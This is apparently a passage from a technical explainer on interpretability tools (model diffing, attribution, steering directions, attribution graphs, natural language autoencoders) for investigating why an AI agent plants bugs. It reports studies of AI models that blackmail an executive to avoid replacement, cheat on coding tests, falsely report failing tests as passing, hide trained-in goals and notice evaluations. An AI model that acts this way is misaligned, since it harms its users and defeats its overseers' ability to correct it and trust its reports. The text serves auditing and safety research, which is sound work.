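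After a reader asked whether another training run would have produced a different list, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds per model. Of the top 200 features, 145 of Llama's and 158 of Qwen's appeared in all three runs. These included all ten of the chosen Llama features but only five of the chosen Qwen features. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) makes this kind of check a rule, counting a difference between two versions only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same training.

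Many of the "misaligned" features also rose in models trained on good medical advice, though usually by less. The researchers suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat training suppresses these features so strongly that almost any further training partly releases them. An investigator who compares a model only with an earlier version of itself may therefore mistake a side effect of training for the cause of a behaviour. The lab would do better to compare its agent with a version that had the same later training minus the suspect part. It would usually have to train that version for the purpose, and would need to know which part to leave out.

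### Reading the training topic from random text

The methods so far use prompts related to the bad behaviour or the bad training. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that unrelated text can be enough. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, feeds 10,000 samples of ordinary text to the models from before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, it takes the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

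$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x$, and $N$ is the number of texts. The result is one vector per position.

The researchers turn these vectors into words in several ways. In one, they insert a vector into the model while it processes a prompt in which each item is followed by a copy of itself, so the model responds with the words closest to the vector. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also add the vector to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions. When they did this with a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about how to bake a cake.

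Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw or quirk. They gave the results to an AI investigator that knew nothing about the training and let it send five prompts to the models. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms, while an investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first investigator identified specific details for 30% of the organisms, and the chat-only investigator for 1%. With the method's results and no prompts, the investigator still identified the general subject for 82%.

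These audits were blind, so knowing the behaviour beforehand isn't always necessary. The lens is better at revealing what the training was about than how it changed the model's behaviour. The investigator could reliably tell from the lens alone that something was wrong with the training data or the behaviour in only three of the six organisms with emergent misalignment. If someone had tampered with the lab's agent by fine-tuning it on examples of sabotage, the lens might expose this quickly, but it would not explain why the agent sabotaged one file and left another alone.

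### Why the traces may be too clear

Minder and colleagues warn that their success may reflect overfitting. In narrow fine-tuning, every example is about roughly the same thing, so a model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this explanation, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. In two of them, predictions on ordinary text improved, as expected if the models had overfitted.

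Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning set weakened the traces, and one unrelated sample for every ten original ones was enough to have a substantial effect. With equal amounts, the investigator's average grade no longer showed that it could identify even the subject. Some of the models also learned the planted facts less well, so weaker training may explain part of the effect. Most importantly for real incidents, broad chat training left little or no trace that the lens could read. Minder and colleagues conclude that success on narrowly trained models may be weak evidence of success on ordinary ones. Some researchers now use the lens as a quality check on new model organisms. *How to train your model organism* (2026), for example, counts how many of the words the lens produces give away the planted behaviour.

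Later work supports the warning but complicates the remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. In the most realistic method, they added the quirk during one of the training stages that had originally turned OLMo 2 into a chat model, whereas the standard methods add it after those stages.

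Szablewski and colleagues then gave the activation differences to an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using the oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average, but in only 10.8% for models with the realistic training. When they trained fresh models on the model organisms' answers, the investigator identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts. They suggest that a fresh model picks up the quirk without the unnatural style of the original training data.

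Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data didn't reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons with the oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were benign, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a large agent that sabotages code. But two models can misbehave equally often and differ greatly in how easy they are to diagnose, so a high score on one set of model organisms is a poor predictor of success in the next incident.

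### Broadly trained models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the 2025 safety report for that model, gives an example from a frontier model. During training, the model increasingly remarked that it was probably being tested, and Anthropic wanted to know whether a corresponding change had occurred inside the model. It trained an SAE on one snapshot of the model, checked that the SAE worked on others, and compared an early snapshot with the final model. On prompts that tempt a model to misbehave, the feature whose activation increased most was one for fake or suspicious content.

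The other features in that top ten included ones for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons in structured data, so much else had changed too. On ordinary chat prompts, most of the top features concerned the formatting of conversations. The ranking alone did not show that the suspicious-content feature was more important than the one for colons. Anthropic could pick out the suspicious-content feature because it already had a behaviour to explain.

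Anthropic then suppressed this feature, three others from the comparison and ten directions it had found in other ways. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in none of 100 test scenarios and mentioned being tested in over 80%. Suppressing any of the directions made these remarks less common, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no misbehaviour. So the model's recognition of tests affected its behaviour. But the four features from the comparison only weakly predicted in which runs the earlier snapshot would misbehave, which suggests that they were a small part of the explanation.

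*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) presents a method meant to make comparisons like this more dependable for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The method pools activations from the base model and many later snapshots, trains one SAE on all of them and then freezes it. Each feature keeps the same direction in every snapshot, so researchers can follow it through training. The lab could use such a record to check whether a suspicious feature rose before or after its agent began planting bugs.

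Another tool, the crosscoder, learns features from two models at once and gives each feature a direction in both. Standard crosscoders can miss the small changes that matter in an audit. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that a version designed to find such changes located at least one feature with a confirmed effect in each of the ten organisms tested, while other SAE-based methods did so in four to six. The new version also produced no convincing false leads when there was no real difference between the models. But these organisms were narrowly trained too, so the concern about readable traces applies.

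### When no clean comparison model exists

The early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from the final model in far more than its recognition of tests. An early version of the lab's agent might have the same problem. For example, it might plant no bugs only because it can't yet write code well enough, and the comparison would then mostly turn up features for programming. If the habit developed gradually over a long period of training, there may be no snapshot that lacks it but is otherwise similar to the final model. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results with a reference model, but they point out that many frontier models have no natural one.

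A crosscoder can compare models with no shared training history. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a model from DeepSeek, and uses steering to test the features that seem relevant to behaviour. The lab could in principle compare its agent with a competitor's agent that doesn't plant bugs, but the two would differ in so many ways that the lab would depend even more on its label and on causal tests.

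Investigators can also compare the two models' outputs without examining their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that using a language model to describe the differences between two models' outputs works about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually produces more general descriptions. This may be enough for a lab that only wants to know how its agent's behaviour has changed. After a confirmed incident, however, the lab already knows the most important change and needs internal access to test what produced it.

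### The largest change need not be the cause

In GPT-4o, nine features rose more than the toxic persona feature, but none of them made Wang and colleagues' final ten. If they had tested only the few largest changes, they would have missed the toxic persona feature, which had the strongest effect. Another of the final ten ranked only 573rd, and two fell outside the top 1,000 when they ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions.

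A cause might also show no large change. Whatever makes the agent plant a bug may be active for only a handful of tokens in thousands, so averaging over a whole transcript can hide it. Training can also change how later layers respond to a feature without changing the feature's activity, and a comparison at one layer would miss this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant of the Activation Difference Lens that estimates how a difference at one layer would affect the model's final layer. However, the estimate uses the original model's later layers, so it can't detect changes that training made there.

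Dupre la Tour and Mossing rank features by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to a particular output. This method doesn't require comparing two versions of a model.

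## Locating a cause within a single model

If the lab has deleted the agent's earlier versions, or finds that they all plant bugs, it still has the agent itself and the contrast pairs from its replays. If it also has an SAE for the agent, it can compute the attribution score that Dupre la Tour and Mossing published in December 2025.

### A cheap estimate of what ablation would do

Ablation would answer the lab's question directly. Take one SAE feature, with a direction $d$ of length one, and one token in the text before the faulty edit, with activation $a$. The lab replaces $a \cdot d$, the activation's position along the feature's direction, with $\bar a \cdot d$, where $\bar a$ is the model's average activation over a large collection of prompts, and checks whether the faulty edit becomes less likely. The usual measure is the log-loss $L$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability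 the model gives to the edit. A less likely edit has a higher loss, so the lab wants to know the change

$$\Delta L = L(a \cdot d \leftarrow \bar a \cdot d) - L(a \cdot d)$$

where the arrow means "replaced by". If $\Delta L$ is positive, the feature was making the faulty edit more likely.

Ablation needs a separate run for every feature, whereas attribution estimates all the changes from one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to decide how to adjust the weights. The backward pass produces the gradient $g$, which lists how fast the loss would change if each number in $a$ increased slightly. The slope of the loss along the feature's direction is then $g \cdot d$, and ablation would move the activation a distance $(\bar a - a) \cdot d$ along that direction. Slope times distance gives a first-order, or straight-line, approximation:

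$$\Delta L \approx (g \cdot d)\,\big((\bar a - a) \cdot d\big) = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d\big) = \delta$$

Suppose a feature for switching off logging has $g \cdot d = -0.02$ and $(a - \bar a) \cdot d = 5$. The first value means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss and make the faulty edit more likely. The second means that the feature is well above its average. Then $\delta = -(-0.02)(5) = +0.10$, so setting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.10 and cut the probability of the faulty edit by about a tenth.

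That score means little alone, because a feature for Python code might also score +0.10 just by making any Python edit more likely. The lab therefore also computes the score for the sound edit in the same contrast pair. If the logging feature's slope is +0.01 for the sound edit, its score there is −0.05, so its two scores differ by 0.15. The Python feature scores +0.10 for both edits, so its difference is zero.

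The factor of 5 is the same in both calculations because the activations on the shared text are identical. The gradients differ because each is computed from the loss on a different edit. Attribution can therefore show which features in the shared text favoured the faulty edit, even without a second version of the model.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these differences over all the tokens in the prompt and over many pairs, then rank the features. A feature at its average level scores zero even if its slope is steep, because it can't have contributed much to that output. They recommend using completions that the model sampled itself, which is another reason for the lab to use real replays.

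### Where the estimate breaks down

The approximation works only if the slope stays roughly constant between the feature's actual value and its average. Suppose one number $x$ inside the agent determines the probability of a bug through an S-shaped curve, which gives 50% at the average value, $x = 0$, and 99.75% at the actual value, $x = 6$. Setting $x$ back to its average would raise the loss by 0.69. But the curve is almost flat at $x = 6$, so attribution estimates a rise of only 0.015 and greatly understates the effect of $x$ on the bug.

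Integrated gradients, a variant that takes more compute, reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. The lab can also reduce the error by starting its replays where the agent plants the bug only some of the time, because the curve is steeper there.

Even an exact calculation of each feature's effect can miss a cause if the model has a backup. If either of two features would be enough to produce the bug, ablating only one changes little, so both look unimportant when tested separately.

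*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared estimates like these with real ablations in four open models, using simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, while probes did so in 17–35%. Part of this gap arose because the probes read only the last token of the prompt, where many relevant features were inactive, so they often predicted no effect.

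The estimates also worked well for steering, up to about the highest strength a feature reached naturally. At five times that strength, most estimates were off by more than half. A bug that takes many lines of code is a harder target than the name of a capital, so the lab should treat its ranking as a shortlist to test with real ablations.

### OpenAI's two case studies

In their first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model with emergent misalignment, which had learned to give inaccurate health information. They chose prompts that it sometimes answered acceptably and sometimes maliciously, collected 35 pairs of answers, and kept the 100 features with the largest attribution differences. Many were obviously connected to misalignment. The words closest to the top features included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

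They then tested all 100 features by steering. They subtracted each feature from the misaligned model, added it to a separate, well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. The attribution list contained more features that could reduce or increase misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

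The second case study used a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of answers, attribution again produced the better list.

This is good evidence that an investigator with labelled examples should use them to rank features, instead of relying on which features changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the advantage to grow when a model's training covered many subjects, since more of the changes would be unrelated to the misbehaviour. That is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

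The lab would be in a weaker position in two ways. First, the 35 pairs came from a range of prompts, so quirks of any one prompt could average out. If the lab's 35 pairs all come from a single transcript, features specific to that transcript may rank highly. Second, attribution needs only one model, but half of the steering tests used another. With only the misbehaving agent, the lab could instead add a feature at moments when the agent usually writes sound code.

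### One feature for two behaviours

The same feature ranked first in both case studies. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing added it to a well-behaved model, it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

In web text, this feature is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments. The words closest to it include "unacceptable", "screaming" and "revolt". Steering towards it made the model's answers aggressive and inflammatory, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

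It is surprising that one feature influences both malice and excessive agreement. This may be because both models had become more willing to take extreme positions, which appeared as hostility in one and overenthusiastic support in the other. The attribution scores are some evidence for this. They come from activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the feature can't have ranked first just because the bad answers contained heated language.

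The steering results are weaker evidence about the cause, because graders will rate a model steered into violent rhetoric as malicious whatever originally went wrong.

The feature probably contributed to both behaviours, but it seems to influence behaviour generally rather than explain either one. It was the top feature in both models, so it can't explain why one became malicious while the other flattered its users. The search method also affects which feature is identified, since the persona-feature study, which compared two versions of a model, found that a toxic persona had the strongest effect on behaviour.

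If a feature like this topped the lab's list, the lab could set that feature to its average value in fresh replays and count the bugs. It could also compute attribution for an unrelated fault, such as rudeness to users. If the same feature came first again, the lab would need to look further down the original list for features specific to sabotage.

### Directions built from labels

The lab can also do without an SAE. It can take the difference between the average activations in its two groups of replays:

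$$d = \bar a_{\text{bug}} - \bar a_{\text{sound}}$$

The lab can instead train a probe on the same two groups. Both methods take little compute and give the lab a single direction to monitor or steer with. Researchers have built directions for character traits, called persona vectors, in much the same way.

Either method can pick up a correlate instead of a cause, and Guo and colleagues give a minimal example. Two numbers inside a model always have the same value, but only the second affects the output. A probe that reads the first number will predict the output perfectly, but changing that number will not affect the output. Ordinary data cannot reveal this, because the two numbers differ only when someone intervenes on one of them.

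In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on reasoning that had earned high or low rewards. Some of its features separated the two groups well, but these features seemed to depend largely on whether the solution was complete. The final answer was boxed in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Length, a finished reasoning section and a boxed answer together separated the groups with a score of 0.70, where chance is 0.5.

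The lab's replays could mislead it in the same way. If the agent tends to plant bugs after several failed attempts at a task, the "sabotage" direction the lab finds may mostly represent failure. The lab could match the two groups on the number of failed attempts, but it can't control for differences it hasn't thought of.

### Desperation and cheating

Building the direction from text that contains no misbehaviour can avoid some of these accidental differences. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who experience each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through the model and used the activations to find a direction for each emotion. To check the directions, Anthropic varied the dose of Tylenol that a user claimed to have taken. As the dose became more dangerous, the "afraid" direction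 became more active and the "calm" direction less active.

Anthropic then used the directions to study known misbehaviour. In one test, an early version of the model worked as an email assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced, and discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Activation along the "desperate" direction spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail. Steering towards "desperate" increased the rate of blackmail, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

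The pattern was similar when the model had to write code to meet requirements that no honest solution could satisfy. "Desperate" rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Adding "desperate" increased cheating, sometimes while the model's reasoning remained composed and methodical, so someone reading only those transcripts would have had no reason to suspect anything like desperation. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters.

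These experiments give good evidence that the directions influence behaviour, but it's less clear that emotion words describe them correctly. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the directions may be a proxy for how the model represents its situation, such as running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction built from stories about desperation would pick up both the emotion and the situation, and Anthropic's method can't separate the two.

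Peiris finds support in Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, desperation rose before cheating, as it had in Sonnet 4.5. But steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards negative emotions, or towards personality traits such as perfectionism, made them rarer. Peiris thinks a model's picture of its situation explains all this more simply. On this view, an agent with no way forward cheats, while an agent with a clear path acts decisively, even when the action is destructive.

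Some of this argument is weak. Peiris takes the model's composed tone while cheating as a sign that desperation didn't cause the cheating, but an internal state can affect a decision without affecting the style of the text. The situational account is also flexible enough to fit almost any result after the fact. Peiris's proposed tests are more useful. One is to run the SAE on the failed coding tasks and see whether features for cheating activate before desperation rises. If they do, desperation is probably a by-product. Another is to measure the emotion directions while a model is hiding what it has done. If they stay flat during calm, deliberate concealment, a monitor based on them would miss some of the most worrying cases.

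Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, offer some evidence on this dispute. They built a "task badness" direction from stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going badly or well. The stories contained no cheating, and the models that wrote them were told to avoid emotional words. In the open model Qwen3.6-27B, activation along this direction rose with the number of failed attempts reported in a message, up to about ten, but not with another number in the same message.

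The main steering test used a coding task with contradictory tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. Qwen cheated in 97% of runs. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then subtracted several directions at the same strength:

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

A random direction made no difference. Nostalgia reduced cheating a little even though it has no connection to the task, which is a reason for caution.

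The researchers also split task badness into the part that 53 emotion directions could account for and the remainder. At equal strength, subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder reduced it to 70%. This is some evidence against the idea that emotion only reflects the situation, but it doesn't rule that idea out, because the emotion directions may themselves contain information about the situation.

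Two other results limit what the lab could conclude from such a direction. The steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before a cheat, so that rise probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering. Also, 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated. An alarm set at a fixed level would therefore produce many false alarms, although the rise within a run was more informative.

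At twice the strength used in the table, Qwen stopped cheating completely, but for a bad reason. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed, which a lab would have missed if it counted only cheating.

The findings also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, so a monitor based on it would detect failure rather than cheating specifically. Subtracting it still reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on a different coding test, which suggests that a direction can influence cheating even if it doesn't identify which runs will cheat.

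### Tracing the steps between features

Attribution graphs are meant to show how possible influences on an output are connected, which attribution scores and labelled directions don't show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku in which readable features replace some of the model's components. In the graph for a given prompt, each node is an active feature, and each edge is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another or to the output.

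When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To test this path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California. Claude then answered "Sacramento".

They also applied the method to a model with a known hidden goal. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed quirks of reward models, which score answers during training, and to keep this secret. One supposed quirk was that reward models gave higher scores to poems that ended with an extra rhyme about the poem itself. Features for these quirks were active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever the subject. Suppressing these features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

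In another conversation, the model listed law schools and then either told the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes (42% of samples) or encouraged them to vote (56%). Suppressing the quirk features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

A third behaviour had a mostly different cause. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate", another of the supposed quirks. The graph showed that most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features and bypassed the quirk features. Training had directly rewarded chocolate, but it had never directly rewarded the extra rhyme. So the rhyme seems to have come from a general tendency to please reward models, while the chocolate was largely a habit. Deception is so hard to label because it requires telling strategy from reflex, and the lab would want to make the same distinction for its planted bug.

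The method often fails, however. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that it could easily miss computations that matter for safety. The method also takes the model's attention as given. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a graph can show that the model used earlier text without showing why. In one example, Claude worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to a maths problem and invented steps that led to it. The graph showed the backward reasoning, but it couldn't explain why the model had relied on the suggestion.

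This gap matters more for agents, because the reason for an action may lie many turns earlier. Attribution graphs are also hard to use on long text. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses the graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skipped all prompts over 550 characters. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) shows, on 15 graphs from one small set of tasks, that language models can do some of the labelling, but the graphs still grow with the text.

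Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, calculate that a 250-token conversation would produce about 128,000 graph nodes across four layers. At that rate, a 100,000-token agent transcript would produce about 51 million. They instead average the activations over each turn before extracting features, which reduces the short conversation to about 5,000 nodes. They used this method to trace how a model went from refusing a request to writing repetitive nonsense over 14 turns, but they still had to prune the graph from 10.4 million edges to about 110,000 and pick out the important paths by hand. The edges also predicted the effects of real interventions less accurately as conversations got longer.

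Averaging over turns works better for a gradual slide like that one than for a planted bug, which may depend on a few tokens in a long turn. For the bug, the lab could use its replays to find the first token where the faulty and correct edits differ, and draw an ordinary graph for that token alone. The graph might show which features produced the first faulty token, but it would include anything attention had brought in from earlier turns without explaining it.

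## Reading a model's activations in words

A feature's label is usually only a few words long, which may not be detailed enough for what the lab wants to know. If a feature for monitoring code is active just before the faulty edit, the agent might be treating the monitoring as broken or as something to remove. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in several sentences, which could in principle show which is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method and applied it to several Claude models.

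### How the training works

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of it. It never sees the transcript. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the original activation, scaled to length one, and $\hat h(z)$ is what the reconstructor produces from the description $z$, the error is

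$$\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

Training reduces the average error over activations from a large body of text, and requires no labels for what those activations mean. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on pairs of descriptions and activations. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by making descriptions that lead to a smaller error more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstructor 0 if it always guesses the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. Their NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

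An unmodified copy of a model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, so the researchers began with a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked which four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

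### What a good reconstruction guarantees

A high score means that this particular reconstructor can rebuild most of the activation from the description, but the description may still be false. This distinction is central to Šekrst and Geld's criticism in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A sentence can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does, much as a number plate identifies a car without describing it.

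In the worst case, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. To check the finished NLAs for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their paragraphs. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses another check, scoring the descriptions with a reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the verbalizer.

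Ordinary false statements are a bigger problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which a scoring model had to match each description to the right activation out of 40. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% of the time when one claim in each was falsified. Swapping in the description of a different activation increased the reconstruction's error by almost 24 degrees, while falsifying a claim increased it by 0.06 degrees. A lab that relied on the score would have almost no warning that one claim in a description was false.

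Deleting claims gives a slightly better signal of which ones are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the results for individual claims were noisy.

Researchers call these false or unsupported details confabulation. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured it in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They split each description into separate claims and had a language model check them against the text the target model had read. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart, and the description gave three wrong names. The descriptions were still informative, since a model that saw only a description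 could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

These percentages may count a claim about what the model expects to come next as unsupported even if the model does expect it. They therefore measure how far to trust an NLA's description of the text, not how often it is wrong about the model's internal state.

More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In three new training runs by Lek and colleagues, confabulation and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues point out that training rewards any text, true or not, that helps recover the activation.

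True information in a description can also go unrewarded. For activations of length one, the smallest expected error that a description allows is $2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the options, but left and right average to zero, so the expected error is 2, the same as with no description. In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, the reconstructor uses the description to clean up a noisy copy of the activation, which rewards ruling options out. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness with a smaller increase in confabulation, so it is a partial remedy.

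The warm start also has a lasting influence on the finished NLAs, which still use the format of Claude's guesses, short paragraphs with bold headings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and adds unknown biases. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting texts rebuilt activations about equally well, although their descriptions differed in plausibility. So a description may sound like a model's thoughts partly because Claude was guessing at a model's thoughts when it wrote the first examples. If those examples had often mentioned scheming, an NLA might too readily describe the planted bug as a scheme.

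Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish these rules only for claims about the text, which they could check. The transcript may contain no evidence for or against a claim in a description that the agent intends to mislead a reviewer.

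### Asking questions and scoring words

An activation oracle lets the lab ask whether its agent expects anyone to review the edit. Researchers train an oracle on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. For instance, if a prompt has told a model to bring up quantum mechanics, they can take activations from later in the conversation and ask what the assistant will talk about. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that adding other training tasks, such as predicting the text around an activation, made oracles better at answering unfamiliar questions. In one demonstration, a model had learned to play a game in which it hinted at the word "tree" without writing it, and the oracle's answers revealed both the game and the word.

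The question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may simply guess yes, so an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted gives stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was minimal, so better oracles may do this less.

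*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a further difficulty, called text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. After an incident, investigators could get the same answer by reading the transcript.

The template lens is much more limited, and that makes it harder to fool. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to build one. Researchers list about 12,700 common words and have Claude write short passages that each stop just before a given word would naturally appear. They run the model on these passages and average its activations at the stopping point. The template for a word $w$ is

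$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average activation before $w$, $\mu$ is the average over all the passages, $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. For a new activation $a$, the lens computes the score $a \cdot t_w$ for every word and lists the words with the highest scores.

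On a transcript in which a model resorted to blackmail, the lens produced the word "blackmail", while a related method that can read only single tokens produced "black" and "ext". The lens only ranks words from a fixed list, so its output can't be an invented story. It still makes mistakes. Some words rank highly on transcripts they have no apparent connection to, and researchers remove them from the list. In early layers, the lens sometimes gives the model's eventual answer instead of the intermediate step.

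Anthropic used both an NLA and the template lens to examine the 2026 break-ins, including the one by Claude Mythos 5. It treated agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that a concept was in the activations, which is reasonable because they tend to fail in different ways. Agreement still wouldn't show that the concept influenced the model's action, or what it referred to. If both tools produced "fake" just before a break-in, the word might refer to the target company, a stolen password or the whole environment.

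### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. This was obvious from the replies without interpretability, but it was unclear why the model used these languages for these users.

In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a distressed user writes at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room, and the model answers in Russian. Anthropic had a tool describe the model's activation at each token of the message. Two descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the obvious suspected trigger, had appeared. At "next", several words earlier, the description included "the text opens with Russian", and at "sitting" it mentioned broken English, "likely translated from Russian". The system card calls this tool an activation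 oracle, but it wrote free descriptions instead of answering questions, and the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presents the case as an NLA result.

Anthropic checked this reading in several ways. For example, an SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". This check mattered because the tool was a fine-tuned early version of Opus 4.6, so it may have had the same tendency to infer that people who write awkward English speak Russian, and could have added that inference itself. An SAE feature is a much simpler readout, with less capacity to add inferences.

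The researchers also changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian, so the switch to Russian didn't depend on the most obvious cue. They then searched the descriptions from five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, for the names of languages. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, long before the model began to write in it, while other foreign languages were almost absent, so the tool wasn't just mentioning foreign languages at random.

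None of the published checks involved suppressing the Russia feature to see whether the model would then reply in English. That would have tested whether the early representation of Russian caused the switch.

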